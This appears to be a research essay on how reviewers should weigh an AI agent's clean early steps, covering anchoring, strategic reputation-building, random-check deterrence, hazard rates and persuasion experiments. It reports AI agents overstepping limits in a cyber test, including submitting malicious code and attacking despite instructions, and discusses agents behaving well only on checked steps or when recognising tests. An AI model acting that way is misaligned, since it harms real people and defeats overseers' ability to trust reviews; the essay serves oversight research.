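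| What the reviewer sees | Trust just before the fault | Trust lost to the fault | Trust at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault only | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Ten clean steps, then a fault | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| A fault, then ten clean steps | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.76 |

The fault lowers the reviewer's trust in the agent by about two-thirds more when it follows a clean start. Even so, the reviewer ends up trusting the agent more than a reviewer who saw only the fault. If both reject the work when their trust is below 0.4, only the reviewer who saw no clean start will reject it.

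The model applies only to evidence that the reviewer has taken in. If the reviewer overlooks the fault, it counts as another clean step and trust rises from 0.83 to 0.84. If the reviewer notices the fault but dismisses it as a harmless quirk, with a strength of −0.1, trust falls only to 0.78. The miss rate therefore has two parts:

miss rate = chance of not noticing + chance of noticing × chance of accepting the fault anyway

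The invented reviewers from earlier let through 30% of faults shown alone and 45% after a clean start. Perhaps they noticed 80% of the faults shown alone and excused one in eight of those, but after a clean start noticed only 60% and excused one in twelve. They would then have been harsher on the faults they noticed after a clean start, but let more through because they noticed fewer.

### Evidence against a simple anchoring story

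Later evidence can outweigh first impressions. In *Sequential Belief Revision in Auditing*, Ashton and Ashton (1988) found that when auditors read a mixture of favourable and unfavourable evidence one item at a time, the later items had more influence on their final belief. The belief-adjustment model predicts this *recency effect* for short sequences.

Auditors may also start out suspicious. *Analysis of Auditors' Perceptions and Over‐reliance on Negative Information* (Morris, 1993) found that auditors anchored on a negative initial mindset. Students in the same experiment showed no such anchor. *Anchor and adjustment heuristic effect on audit judgement* (Presutti, 1995) reports an experiment in which information from the previous year made auditors less confident that the error rate in a sample was acceptable. Both results suggest that training or extra background can make people more careful.

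Trust in machines can also fall sharply. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments in which people chose whether to tie a bonus to an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. People who had watched the algorithm forecast, and seen it make errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. They also lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

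These findings do not show that a clean start is harmless. The researchers showed the bad evidence to the auditors and the forecasters' audience, but the reviewer of a database transfer has to find it first. The recency effect also may not last for 40 steps. Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to become less responsive to new evidence in long sequences (roughly 17 items or more). If the reviewer's *α* had fallen from 0.5 to 0.2 after 34 clean steps, the same recognised fault would lower trust by 0.16, less than it would at the very start.

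### The reviewer at step 35

Suppose the reviewer keeps reading after step 10 and misses the faulty rule at step 27. At step 35 the agent deletes the backup before anyone has compared the two databases.

If the reviewer has anchored on the opening steps, when the agent was mostly looking at data, they will underestimate the risk and give the deletion only a few seconds. They could follow Kinney and Uecker's advice and write down what a safe step 35 should look like before reading it. More time should also help, since Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *Deciding Fast and Slow* that it reduced anchoring on an AI's answers.

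A complacent reviewer might approve the step while working on something else. The obvious remedy is to give reviewers no other work while they review risky steps. Reviewers could also do an occasional step themselves. In a separate experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting drop in performance when people took a task back from the machine after ten minutes, but they did not test whether doing the task made people better at catching the machine's failures.

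A reviewer who has come to expect no faults may understand the deletion correctly but want more proof before stopping the run. This habit is hard to break. Of seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in later work, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also caused more false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Seeded errors are the nearest equivalent to those bursts in AI review. Managers could also tell reviewers how much harm a miss would do, since that should determine how much proof they require.

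If there is a halo effect, the reviewer who sees the deletion assumes that such a careful agent had a reason for it. In that case, it would help to show step 35 to someone who hasn't seen the agent's good start, or to review the deletions from many runs together, as Kahneman did with essays. The new reviewer would still need a neutral description of the task to know that the backup mattered.

A record of which steps the reviewer opened, how long they spent and what they wrote would help show which mechanism was at work. A complacent reviewer may never have opened step 35, while one influenced by a halo effect may have left a comment explaining why the deletion was fine. If the reviewer recognises the deletion as a mistake, they will probably trust the agent much less and may recheck the earlier steps, giving them a second chance to find the rule at step 27.

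## The case that good early behaviour may be strategic

In both arguments so far, the agent's errors are accidents. Good early behaviour can be strategic only if the agent can tell which steps the reviewer checks and has something to gain from acting differently on the others. If both are true, even a reviewer who never gets tired or careless learns very little from early steps without errors.

### An adviser who may be an enemy

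Economists studied this problem in people before AI agents existed. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a decision maker who has to rely on an adviser without knowing the adviser's motives. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what the decision maker wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The adviser reports the relevant facts, truthfully or not, before each of a series of decisions, some more important than others. After each decision, the decision maker finds out whether the report was true. Friends don't lie, so a single lie exposes an enemy. The enemy therefore builds trust with accurate reports when little is at stake, then lies when a lot is.

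Suppose a decision maker faces two decisions, with stakes of 1 and 10, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the adviser is a friend. Each decision depends on a fact that is equally likely to be true or false. The decision maker picks a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true), and loses the stake times the squared distance from the right answer, so the best number to pick is the probability that the fact is true. If the adviser is an enemy, the adviser gains whatever the decision maker loses.

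In the second decision, the enemy lies because there is no future trust to protect. The decision maker expects enemies to lie here and gives the report 80% credence, and so loses 10 × 0.8² = 6.4. If the enemy had already been caught lying, the report would be worthless, and the decision maker would pick 0.5 and lose 10 × 0.5² = 2.5.

At the first decision, a decision maker who expects even enemies to tell the truth will follow the report completely, and a lie would cost 1 × 1² = 1. The enemy's choice is then:

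| Enemy's plan | Gain from first decision | Gain from second decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie at once | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Tell the truth, then lie | 0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The enemy tells the truth in the first report, as a friend would, so the decision maker learns nothing from it and trust should stay at 80%. Someone who wrongly assumed that enemies lie half the time would raise trust to 89% and lose 7.9 when the enemy lies in the second report.

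More generally, if trust starts at *t*, which must be above one half, an enemy is sure to tell the truth first when

first stake ≤ second stake × (*t*² − ¼)

With *t* at 80%, the second decision has to matter at least 2.6 times as much as the first. If both stakes are 10, waiting is less attractive. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its plan, the enemy lies at the first decision about 83% of the time, and a truthful first report raises trust to 96%. Good behaviour is informative when an agent with bad intentions would have gained from behaving badly. Such an agent would gain little by doing damage in the low-risk opening steps of the database transfer, so those steps are a poor test of its intentions.

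An agent can have a strategic reason to behave well early even if the decision maker isn't very trusting. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) showed that a small amount of uncertainty about a player's motives can make building a reputation worthwhile, even in a game with a known last round.

Raising the stakes gradually may still be a good policy. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies a similar game in which the receiver of the advice is the one with hidden motives, and one of the players chooses the stakes in each round. When the possible conflict of interest is large and the receiver's reputation is poor, the best equilibrium for both players is to start with small stakes and let them grow. The larger the conflict, the smaller the first stakes and the faster they grow. A biased receiver acts against the sender's interests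 with some probability in each round, so every good action raises the receiver's reputation. This supports the earned-autonomy schemes to some extent, since they can get useful work out of an agent of doubtful loyalty. But most of the stakes are in the last rounds, when a biased player has the least reason to hold back.

In both models, a betrayal is always discovered. But a reviewer who accepts steps 11 to 40 unread may never discover one, in which case the agent can do the same thing on the next job.

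### How much checking deters a bad step

Suppose an agent gains *g* from a bad step that nobody catches, loses *L* if the reviewer catches it, and gets nothing extra for a correct step. The reviewer checks the step with probability *q*, and a check always reveals the fault. The expected gain from the bad step is:

(1 − *q*)*g* − *qL*

This is zero or less when

*q* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *L*)

If the penalty for being caught, *L*, is nine times the gain from a bad step, *g*, checking each step with a probability of 10% is enough to deter the agent. A reviewer who reads ten of the 40 steps at random checks each one with a probability, *q*, of 25%, which deters the agent as long as *L* is at least three times *g*. Reading steps 1 to 10 instead takes about as long, but makes *q* equal to 1 for those steps and 0 for the rest. A harsher penalty can't deter bad steps after step 10, because no one checks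 them.

Real reviewers also miss some faults in the steps they check. If they miss a fraction *m* of those faults, the condition becomes *q* ≥ *g*/((1 − *m*)(*g* + *L*)). At the 45% miss rate from the invented carry-over example, the reviewer would have to check 18% of steps instead of 10%. If the formula gives a number above 1, even checking every step would not deter the agent.

Deterrence depends on the agent's own estimate of *q*, the probability that a step is checked. An agent that wrongly believes every step is checked will behave well throughout. If it can instead tell which steps are checked, it will treat *q* as 1 on those steps and 0 on the others.

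### What a penalty means for a trained model

For an AI agent, which has no salary or career to lose, *L* can be a reduction in reward during training. Training makes actions that earn more reward more likely, so if a bad step earns *g* extra when it passes and loses *L* when caught, training will encourage it whenever (1 − *q*)*g* − *qL* is positive. The deterrence condition therefore applies even if the model has no information about penalties. Whether it is met depends on how often the developer checks each kind of step during training.

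After release, a developer can retrain or withdraw a model that misbehaves, but that threat affects the model's choices only if the model expects it and has some aim that retraining or withdrawal would frustrate. Assuming this is a much bigger step than assuming that training shapes habits. If the assumption is false, the threat will not improve a deployed agent's behaviour, although catching a bad step still lets somebody repair it.

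### Strategic or merely uneven

A system can behave well only on checked steps without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose a developer trains an agent on long tasks but grades only the first ten steps of each. Training then rewards care in those steps and does nothing to discourage shortcuts later, so the agent may end up careful early and sloppy late. A reviewer who reads only the first ten steps will then be misled as badly as by a strategic agent.

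An experimenter could try to tell a strategic agent from one that is only uneven by changing what the agent believes about the checks. A strategic agent that learns the reviewer will read step 27 and not step 5 should become more careful at step 27 and less careful at step 5, while an uneven agent should carry on as before. The kind of fault is another clue. The rule that dropped customers without phone numbers served no obvious purpose, so it was probably a mistake.

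In an intermediate case, an agent may have learned in training that care is rewarded whenever a situation looks like a test, and developed a habit of being careful in such situations. Its behaviour will depend on signs of a check, as a strategic agent's would, even if it never plans anything. The experiment would show that a clean prefix is misleading, but not whether habit or strategy is the cause.

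Whether an agent is strategic or merely uneven matters most for what a reviewer can learn from past runs. If it is uneven, the reviewer can use its old mistakes to decide where to look next time, and more training on late steps should help. A strategic agent, however, may misbehave at different steps when the reviewer changes which ones are checked.

### Models that recognise tests

Safety testing before release is like verifying early steps on a larger scale, because the developer observes how a model behaves in tests and infers how it will behave afterwards. Studies of whether models can recognise tests, and act differently when they do, therefore offer the closest thing to direct evidence on whether good early behaviour is strategic.

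The AI Security Institute investigated this after an incident in July 2026. It had given Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a cybersecurity challenge to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project.

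In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated challenges in which a similar attack was possible but out of bounds. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Among three newer Anthropic models, Opus 5 tried in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none.

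The newer Anthropic models look much safer than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that the task was a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs. Models that suspected this generally did not attack, so the researchers could not confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the improvement.

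Recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, and still attacked in about a third. A model that suspects a simulation can look worse than it is because it may reason that nobody can get hurt, while one that suspects an alignment test has a reason to be careful and can look better than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has recognised the test.

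Models sometimes held back because an attack seemed impractical, which had nothing to do with training or tests. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, and when it held back, this was the main reason in its written reasoning. Mythos 5 usually gave the same reason on the runs where it stopped. As with the adviser's small first decision, good behaviour when a bad step would achieve nothing is weak evidence of how a model will behave when one would help it.

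Anthropic also treats test awareness as a problem. For its Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, it used tools that read a model's internal states to look for signs that the model was treating a situation as a test. In 43% of audit transcripts, those signs were connected to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures come from cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, which criticises the card for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. The criticism seems fair, because a reviewer would want to know whether the model behaves better when it treats a situation as a test, and the 43% figure could be compatible with a large difference or almost none.

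Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses pervasive misalignment separately from misalignment that depends on context. Good behaviour in verified early steps is evidence mainly against the pervasive kind. The report rates it very unlikely that the company has missed severe pervasive misalignment, but acknowledges that test awareness may be more common than the company believes and that context-dependent problems may be harder to find than it expects. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because the cybersecurity incidents had made the company less certain.

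### How much suspicion is reasonable

Most observed failures, including the July incident, look more like ordinary errors than like strategy. Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether Mythos 5 would stop if it had better information. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding details that showed the maintainer of the targeted software was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample. In another version of the test, which included an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

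This is alarming, and it shows that correct answers to questions are a poor guide to what a model does on a long task. But the researchers' explanation is fairly mundane. They suggest that the model's training carried over better to answering direct questions than to long, difficult work. The model's arguments for attacking were biased towards whatever would let it finish the task. As the task went on, it also became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. The researchers think its motive was probably to finish the task, but admit that this is hard to establish, partly because they relied on the model's own written reasoning.

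Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested more directly for deliberate sabotage in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They gave four models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the role of coding assistant in an AI lab and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model that recognised the test might also have refrained from sabotage.

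A reviewer can allow for the possibility that an agent is strategic without assuming that it is. With *b* = 99 in the earlier formula, the reviewer expects an error rate of 1%. The reviewer might add a 5% chance that the agent is strategic, meaning that it always passes the first ten steps and always does something bad later. After ten clean steps, the chance that the other 30 are all correct is then 74%, compared with 78% if the reviewer rules out strategy. The difference is small because the reviewer already had good reason to think the agent was reliable.

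For an unfamiliar agent, with *b* = 1, the same 5% chance that the agent is strategic matters much more. An ordinary agent of unknown quality would complete ten steps without an error only one time in 11, while a strategic one always would. Ten clean steps therefore raise the probability that the agent is strategic from 5% to 37%. Allowing for this possibility lowers the chance that the rest is sound from 27% to 17%. When an agent that was expected to struggle makes a perfect start, the reviewer should become somewhat suspicious as well as more hopeful.

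Treating every agent as an opponent would waste a lot of effort. Accidental errors often come from difficult steps or missing information, so a reviewer can look for them where the work is hard. If the ten riskiest steps of the database transfer contained 90% of its accidental errors, a reviewer who read those ten carefully would catch nearly all of them, while one who read ten steps at random would catch a quarter on average. But a strategic agent could predict that the reviewer would read the riskiest steps and misbehave elsewhere, so the reviewer would also need to check some of the other steps at random to deter it.

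## Are later steps as reliable as earlier ones?

A reviewer who reads steps 1 to 10 of the database transfer and accepts the rest is relying on an assumption about where errors occur. How risky this is depends on the hazard, which is the chance that a step goes wrong when every step before it was correct. The hazard can stay level, fall or rise as the work goes on, and how much the reviewer can infer about later steps from an error-free start differs in each case.

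### Three shapes of hazard

If the hazard is constant at 1%, steps 11 and 40 each have a 1% chance of going wrong. A reviewer then learns something from ten clean steps only if they don't already know the rate, as in the earlier Beta calculation.

The hazard, meaning the chance that the next step goes wrong given that no earlier step has, falls when some runs are easier than others. Suppose half of all runs are easy, with an error rate of 0.2% per step, and half are hard, with an error rate of 5%. The first step goes wrong in 2.6% of runs. Hard runs tend to go wrong sooner, so 62% of the runs that get through ten steps without an error are easy, and the hazard has dropped to 2.0%. By step 40 it is 0.8%. Each run's error rate stays the same, but the longer a run goes without an error, the more likely it is to be an easy one.

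The hazard rises when confusion builds up, for instance because the agent loses track of which tables it has already changed. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1% and grows by 0.1 percentage points with every step, reaching 4% at step 40. The chance that the first ten steps are all correct is then 95%. A reviewer who applied the average error rate from those steps to the other 30 would expect an 85% chance that they are all correct, but the true figure is 46%.

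| Hazard | At step 1 | At step 11 | At step 40 | Chance that steps 11 to 40 are all right | The same chance after ten clean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1% | 1% | 1% | 74% | 74% |
| Falling | 2.6% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 58% | 67% |
| Rising | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 46% | 46% |

### The half-life of an AI agent

The best-known evidence on this question comes from METR, a research organisation that tests how long a task AI agents can complete. It measures length by the time a skilled person would need. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard fits METR's results about as well as the more complicated curve that METR had used. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, its success rate decays like a radioactive substance:

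success rate on a task of length *t* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *h* is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a task has a 25% chance of finishing one twice as long. The model also predicts that the longest task an agent can do 80% of the time is 32% as long as its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated 15 minutes at 80% success and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 25%. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given how noisy the data were.

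Ord changed position in February 2026. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, *k*, for the direction of the hazard:

success rate = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*)

The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is lower and rises if *k* is higher. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that *k* was significantly below 1 for every AI model, clustering around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for humans. On the face of it, a falling hazard is good news for anyone who accepts an agent's work after a clean start.

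However, these fits compare short tasks with different, longer tasks, and METR's data show only whether the agent completed each one. Ord pointed out in a footnote to the 2025 paper that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would make the hazard appear to fall even if it were constant within every task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a fitted *k* below 1 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. When Zhao simulated tasks that varied in difficulty but had a constant hazard, the usual fit gave a *k* of 0.53, lower than the value that had persuaded Ord.

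Repeated attempts at the same task can help, because an agent tends to pass easy tasks every time and fail hard ones every time. In Zhao's model, an agent is as likely to pass a task in both of two attempts as it is to pass a task 2^(1/*k*) times as long in one attempt. With a constant hazard, for example, passing a one-hour task twice is as likely as passing a two-hour task once. If the hazard rises, passing the one-hour task twice is more likely.

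Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. Pairs of runs from separate batches pointed to a rising hazard for the five most capable models in the older release, and for three of the five that Zhao could test in the newer one. But the evidence for a rise in the newer release disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks whose length was measured by timing people. METR's data therefore do not show that agents become more reliable as a task goes on, and the evidence that they become less reliable is suggestive at best.

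METR's more recent results show large improvements but do not settle whether the hazard rises or falls during a task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time, compared with about an hour in March 2025. If the hazard is constant, a 27-hour half-life means a 2.5% chance of failure per hour of human work and an 81% chance of completing an eight-hour task. The agent would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to 23 minutes. If the hazard instead falls during the task, with a *k* of 0.6, the agent would be 99% reliable only on tasks of less than a minute and a half. METR does not publish a 99% estimate because, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an accurate one would require many more tasks, including very short ones.

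Human working time may also be a poor measure of how much an agent has to get right. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Under the half-life model, an agent that succeeded on 95% of two-minute tasks would succeed on only 46% of 30-minute ones. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time.

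### The same steps inside a longer task

Zhao's test of METR's data relies on an assumption that matters to any reviewer, which is that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps would be on their own. To check it, Zhao gave a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic in which each value depended on the one before:

*x*ₖ = *a*ₖ*x*ₖ₋₁ + *b*ₖ

The prompt listed all the values of *a* and *b*. Each 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task. The model attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48.

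Three further experiments gave the same result. In one, among runs with no earlier error, the failure rate over steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% in the short task and 13.4% in the long one. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, doubling the task from 48 steps to 96 cut the success rate on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to have been the biggest cause, although they added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B.

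A reviewer should be careful about counting error-free steps from short jobs as evidence about a long one, because an agent that has moved ten small databases without error may be less reliable on a big one, even at the first table.

Later steps were also less reliable than earlier ones within the same run. If steps 25 to 48 were no riskier than steps 1 to 24, the chance of getting all 48 right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment, the average success rate over 48 steps was about 50 percentage points below that minimum. This shows only that the risk of error rose in some of the chains, but the shortfall is very large.

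Zhao then gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, with the correct value of step 24 as its starting point. Errors became about as rare as in the first 24 steps. This suggests that a reviewer who has verified steps 1 to 10 of the database transfer might do better to start a fresh agent from that verified state than to trust the first agent's later steps. This might not work as well outside arithmetic, because a fresh agent would lose whatever the first one had learned about the old database.

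### Errors that follow errors

An agent usually works with a record of its own earlier output, including its mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes further mistakes more likely. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main comparison, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

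The models also became less accurate on individual turns. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. To find out why accuracy fell, they replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the models were. They call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will tend to follow a history full of errors with more errors.

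A history with no errors removed the self-conditioning effect, but accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length itself also reduces accuracy somewhat. Length reduced accuracy much less in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But larger size did not prevent self-conditioning.

"Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before answering, did not show self-conditioning. The Qwen3 thinking models' accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every previous answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to get the task right rather than to continue the text in front of them. Another is that the history left out their earlier reasoning, so they started each turn fresh. The second explanation is plausible because removing earlier turns also helped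 non-thinking models.

Self-conditioning affects how many errors follow the first, but it cannot raise the hazard as defined here, because the hazard concerns only the first error, when the model has no earlier errors to follow. Suppose a mistake at step 20 raises the error rate from 1% to 10%. The last 20 steps will then contain two mistakes on average instead of 0.2, and a reviewer who reads a few of those steps has a fair chance of noticing that something is wrong. A thinking model that makes a mistake at step 20 may do the rest perfectly, which is better for the customer but leaves the reviewer only one mistake to find.

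Error-free early steps therefore give some protection to models that do not think, because these models then have no earlier errors to imitate, but error-free steps do not protect any model from the effects of length.

### Where errors enter failed work

Studies of failed work mostly find that the errors start early. Zhao and colleagues (a different Zhao) annotated 1,184 failed coding runs and found that by step 7, half of the agents had made the error that led to the failure. Wang and colleagues had a language model trace the faults in 95 failed runs, mostly attempts to answer research questions. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through, which would be around step 7 of the database transfer.

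Mathematical proofs show a similar pattern. In *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?*, Yang, Tazwar and colleagues (2026) asked four models to prove 34 research-level results about route-planning algorithms for robots. The first error came on average 24% of the way through the proof when the models had no help, and 31% of the way through when the prompt included both the key lemmas and the result to prove.

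The average of 24% is about what one would expect if the later parts of the proofs were just as unreliable as the opening. Yang and colleagues counted roughly four errors in each faulty proof. If four errors fall at random places in a proof, the first will be 20% of the way through on average. These figures therefore don't show that later steps are safer.

The relative position of a fault in an agent's run can also be misleading, because failures make runs longer. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can stretch a task of 20 operations to 80. A fault at operation 10 would then be an eighth of the way through the run, although halfway through the planned work.

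The coding runs provide better evidence that the hazard falls. About 66% of the runs failed, and the average run had 35 steps. A constant hazard of 3% per step would produce that failure rate, but half of the failures would then begin by about step 13, whereas half actually began by step 7. The comparison is rough because runs varied in length and agents sometimes recovered from errors. The early failures may also come largely from tasks that were too hard for the agent, as in the mixture of easy and hard transfers.

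Although errors are concentrated at the start, checking only the early steps would miss many failing runs. If a perfect reviewer read the first seven steps of each coding run and rejected every run that had already made its decisive error, they would still accept about 590 failing runs along with the 610 successful ones. The failure rate would be 49% among accepted runs, down from 66% among all runs. Newer models should do better than the ones in this study, which date mostly from 2025, but the reviewer would still miss errors made after the seventh step.

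A real reviewer would catch fewer of the early errors, because many of them look harmless at first. In the coding runs, the median point at which the agent could no longer recover was around step 12, but the first visible sign of trouble came around step 16. Someone who read ten steps and saw nothing wrong might well have missed the decisive error.

Later steps can expose such errors. Wang and colleagues found that in 68 of their 95 failed runs, evidence contradicting the agent's mistaken belief was available before the run ended. In 32 of those runs, the evidence was already there when the fault occurred, and in the other 36 it appeared only afterwards. The agents acted on it in only seven runs. Reading the later steps is therefore partly a way to recheck the earlier ones, using information the reviewer did not have the first time.

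### When mistakes are expensive

A reliable step may still need more checking than an unreliable one if a mistake there would be very damaging. Suppose each of the first ten steps of the database transfer has a 2% chance of an error that takes ten minutes to fix. The expected repair time for all ten is two minutes. If deleting the backup at step 35 has only a 0.2% chance of being a mistake, but that mistake would take 500 hours to fix, the expected repair time for that step is an hour.

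These failure studies can't show whether an agent's most consequential actions usually come late, as one would expect of a sensible agent, which inspects data before changing it and tests software before deploying it. Zhao and colleagues' agents worked in isolated test environments, and in 92 of Wang and colleagues' 95 runs no action affected a shared or outside system. One counterexample is the run in which an agent renamed itself "Alex Turner". It made both of its outside changes before the 81 turns it spent waiting for a reply, so a reviewer would have caught them by reading only the beginning but missed them by reading only the end.

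The damage may also come long after the error that caused it. In 74 of the 95 runs, the agent kept a faulty belief or plan and used it again. An agent that wrongly decides at step 7 that the old database is a spare copy might delete it at step 35 with a correctly written command. To catch this, the reviewer has to check the belief behind the command as well as the command itself. Wang and colleagues judged that checking agents' beliefs against the state of their environment would have addressed 43% of the failures, although they did not rerun any agents to test this.

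Restoring an agent to an earlier state does not reliably correct a fault. Wang and colleagues estimate that returning the agent to the moment before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have made the same mistake. With some current rollback systems, a restored agent can also repeat completed actions, including payments.

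## Do people check AI less carefully after it has done well?

Jones and colleagues ran the closest test so far. In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, probability, logic and general facts, and rated how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered those five again. The adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers had instructed it to argue for a particular answer, whether or not that answer was true.

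In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Students learned the right answer after each conversation, so the first four resemble verified early steps and the fifth resembles the next step after them.

When the adviser argued for a false answer in the fifth conversation, it persuaded 96% of the students who had seen it be right every time and 71% of those who had seen it be right only half the time. But the groups had only 24 and 21 students, so the gap reflects one unpersuaded student in the first group and six in the second. Across all fifth conversations, including those in which the adviser was right, the figures were 95% and 80%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The perfect record did shift students' confidence significantly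 more than the mixed record.

The fifth question was always one the student had been unsure about, which made persuasion easier. Even an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61% of students.

### When nobody confirms the record

Jones and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 128 students who never learned the right answers. In the fifth conversation, the adviser persuaded about nine in ten students, regardless of whether it had been right always, half the time or never.

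A third experiment randomly assigned feedback to 420 students. This time the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often people adopted the adviser's answer to the last question in each experiment.

| Experiment | Feedback on earlier answers | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
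|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Third | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| Fourth, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| Fourth, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

In the third experiment, a perfect adviser persuaded 67% of students who had received feedback but only 38% of those who had not. With around 50 students in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. It suggests that a good record adds to trust only when people know it is good, as a reviewer does after properly checking steps 1 to 10 of the database transfer.

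However, students also learned from the feedback that they had been confident and wrong on two of the first four questions. That experience may make someone more likely to give in to any adviser with a good argument. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the effect came from thinking better of the adviser and how much from thinking worse of oneself. A reviewer could lose confidence in the same way, for instance after querying several odd-looking steps that turn out to be right.

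Other students in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint from the AI, with no conversation. Among those given feedback, 25% followed the hint when the AI had always been right, and 6% when it had always been wrong. Even an AI that had always been right persuaded far fewer students when it gave no argument. An agent that explains each step well may therefore get errors past a reviewer more easily than one that only lists its commands.

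### Trust that was there at the start

The fourth experiment best tests whether trust grows. Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online and gave each an adviser, either GPT-5 or another participant. Everyone received feedback. The last question was no harder or easier to argue about than the earlier ones, and the adviser was right about it half the time.

When an AI adviser disagreed with someone in their first conversation, it persuaded them 83% of the time, averaged across advisers that went on to be right every time and those that went on to be right half the time. In the last conversation, advisers with a perfect record persuaded people 90% of the time. The rise was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained.

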